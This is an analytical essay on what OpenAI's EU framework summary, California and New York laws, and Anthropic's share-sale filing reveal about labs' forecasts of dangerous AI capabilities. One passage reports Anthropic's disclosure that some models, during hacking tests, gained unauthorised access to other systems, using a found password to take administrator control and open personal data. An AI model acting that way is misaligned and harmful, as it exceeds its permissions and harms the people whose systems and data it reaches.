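OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and calls it the public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU. The summary describes three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It contains no estimate of when a model will reach the next tier and does not identify the tiers that OpenAI's models have already reached.

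Readers can infer the starting point for hacking from OpenAI's other statements. Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 follows the Critical one. OpenAI had treated its models as High since February, so the forecast it had to give the AI Office in May was for Tier 3. After 71 days, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. After 96 days, it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

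The estimate in the full framework on 28 May, which the AI Office may know, would therefore be an unusually good test of OpenAI's foresight. A median of three months would have been an excellent forecast, whereas two years would show that the company was as surprised as everyone else.

The code does not require OpenAI to publish the estimate, so its absence from the summary does not show that OpenAI failed to make one. However, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for labs that want to follow the code, has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". OpenAI's summary covers most of the template's other main subjects, so OpenAI either left the dates out on purpose or never wrote them.

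The May summary also stops at Tier 3. In METR's template, a lab always defines at least one tier beyond what its models can do. If OpenAI follows that practice, it will need a fourth tier for hacking now that Astra has reached the third, and its description will show which hacking capabilities it expects next.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's new law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers risk tiers, protections for model weights, and plans for responding to incidents, but did not mention timeline estimates. Google's public framework cites a company paper that includes a 2030 date, but omits the date itself.

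### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, they must also publish a report before releasing a powerful new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Companies also give the state confidential summaries of the risks posed by models they use only internally.

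The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the law firm ZwillGen warns that such statements may now lead to civil liability. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lab can safely publish a forecast that turns out wrong, but not one that it knows its own tests contradict.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, including a ban on false or misleading statements. It gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a lab to estimate when its models will become dangerous.

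California's penalties are small for companies of this size. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed a penalty for a first violation of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or $100 million for a model with a computing cost of $1 billion.

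The chance of getting caught may also be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A whistleblower with access to internal forecasts could still do far more than $1 million of damage to a lab.

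### Why a required policy reveals less

When a lab publishes a safety policy voluntarily, the policy's existence is evidence about what the lab expects, because a lab that saw no danger might not publish one. Suppose a lab with short timelines would publish a policy with probability 0.8, and a lab with long timelines with probability 0.4. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a lab has short timelines should become 67% confident on seeing its policy. Once the law requires a policy, both kinds of lab publish one, so the reader should stay at 50%.

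Legal requirements can also affect which risks a policy covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal framework of May 2026 has a category for harmful manipulation. Signatories of the EU code must always assess four risks, including manipulation, so the new category does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had changed its mind about what its models would soon be able to do. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it, so it also does not have to give the EU a forecast for that risk.

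OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm differently. Its voluntary policy covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion, close to the definition in California's law, so the lower threshold isn't by itself evidence that OpenAI has become much more worried about smaller disasters.

Legislators have mostly copied what labs already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest American state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice passed. Required documents are therefore most informative where the law requires more than labs already did, as the EU's timeline requirement does.

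A lab may also promise less in a document that a court can enforce. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. In December 2025 it praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later it openly withdrew its own higher-level commitments, citing competition. The law did not prevent this, and labs can revise even their compliance frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons.

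### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must publish before first selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if such a document misstates or omits a material fact, even by honest mistake. Listed companies usually have some legal protection for their forecasts, but it does not cover a first sale of shares.

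Companies list every risk they can think of because leaving one out could expose them to lawsuits. If one more warning costs a company $1 million in lost demand for its shares, and omitting it would cost $1 billion in lawsuits if the danger came about, the company should include any risk with a probability above 0.1%. The risk factors in Anthropic's filing fill more than 90 pages, about a third of the document, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

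The most dramatic warnings are not very informative. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which it could have written whether it put the chance at 1% or 50%. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more specific. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

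Statements about the past or present are more useful because a court can check them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

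Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, according to the news site Infobae. Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest therefore came true at his company up to a year late. The figure is a poor measure of how close Claude is to automating research, since Anthropic estimated that Claude led only about a quarter of its research work in August.

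On 2 November, Anthropic added to its original filing that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The policy sets this threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

The words "may imminently" commit Anthropic to very little. But the sentence also describes what its internal estimates indicate, and that would be a false statement of fact if they indicated nothing of the kind. Suppose a lab would include the sentence with probability 0.5 if its estimates pointed to the threshold within months, and with probability 0.05 if they did not. A reader who was 50% confident that such estimates exist should then become 91% confident after reading it, though the estimates themselves could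 be wrong.

Anthropic may have added the sentence because of new results, or because its lawyers wanted the filing to match what its researchers were saying elsewhere. The warning may also appeal to investors, since it is good news for those who accept the company's core business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that this plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

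### What the computing contracts reveal

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. These are credible evidence of what the company expects, because some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Still, AI would not need to be as extraordinary as the total suggests to justify the spending.

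Rijo reports that the spending covers about two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the average yearly commitment is about two-thirds of its annualized revenue.

The payments probably won't be spread evenly. If 80% fell in the first six years, Anthropic would owe about $119 billion a year, or 1.8 times its current annual revenue. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that rate it would reach $119 billion a year in less than five months. Anthropic would need more than that to cover staff and other expenses. But it could justify the contracts by expecting strong growth in sales of tools like today's, without expecting AI to automate research.

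The contracts also reflect a past mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that it had underestimated how much computing it would need. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. This spending was one of the two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. After that shortage, Anthropic would want a larger reserve of computing even if its forecast of AI progress hadn't changed.

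Anthropic's contracts commit it for years, but its customers can cut their use quickly. Such contracts would be very risky for a company that expected AI progress to stall, so they are fairly good evidence that Anthropic does not expect a stall. They give little indication of which capabilities it expects, because the same chips can train a model that designs experiments or run one that answers customer complaints.

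### Whether every audience heard the same thing

Anthropic has made enough statements about AI speeding up its own development to compare what it tells each audience.

| Audience | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Roadmap (February 2026, same wording in October) | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of top research teams is plausible as soon as early 2027 |
| The public, with a fuller text for some staff | Risk Report (August 2026) | AI is increasing the pace of progress but has not doubled it |
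| Investors | Amended filing (2 November 2026) | Internal estimates indicate that it may imminently meet its definition of dramatic acceleration |
| The EU's AI Office | Full safety framework | Confidential, but the code requires an estimate |

The three public statements are consistent on timing. A lab that had not doubled its pace in August, but whose models were quickly taking over more of its research, could reasonably expect by November that it would reach the threshold within months. Early 2027 was then two to six months away.

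Anthropic gave investors the most current version. In November, its safety pages still had a sentence from February about what was "plausible". The filing is public, so Anthropic was not hiding anything, but news about a safety policy's thresholds should appear first in the policy itself.

The filing may also conflict with Anthropic's safety schedule. The company plans to have its "eyes on everything" monitoring, due on 1 January 2027, ready by the time a model reaches this threshold. If "imminently" meant within two months, a model could reach the threshold before the monitoring is ready.

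Anthropic's messages about danger are harder to compare. Journalists called its risk factors the most extreme in the history of such filings, whereas Mowshowitz thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The journalists were comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere, which is the relevant comparison for consistency. One warning does appear in both places. Anthropic told investors that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and its October roadmap update had given the public much the same warning about automated research.

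The largest gap is between the filing and what Anthropic did next. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Within five weeks, Anthropic had postponed its next main training run and paused the general release of new advanced models, without waiting for its rivals.
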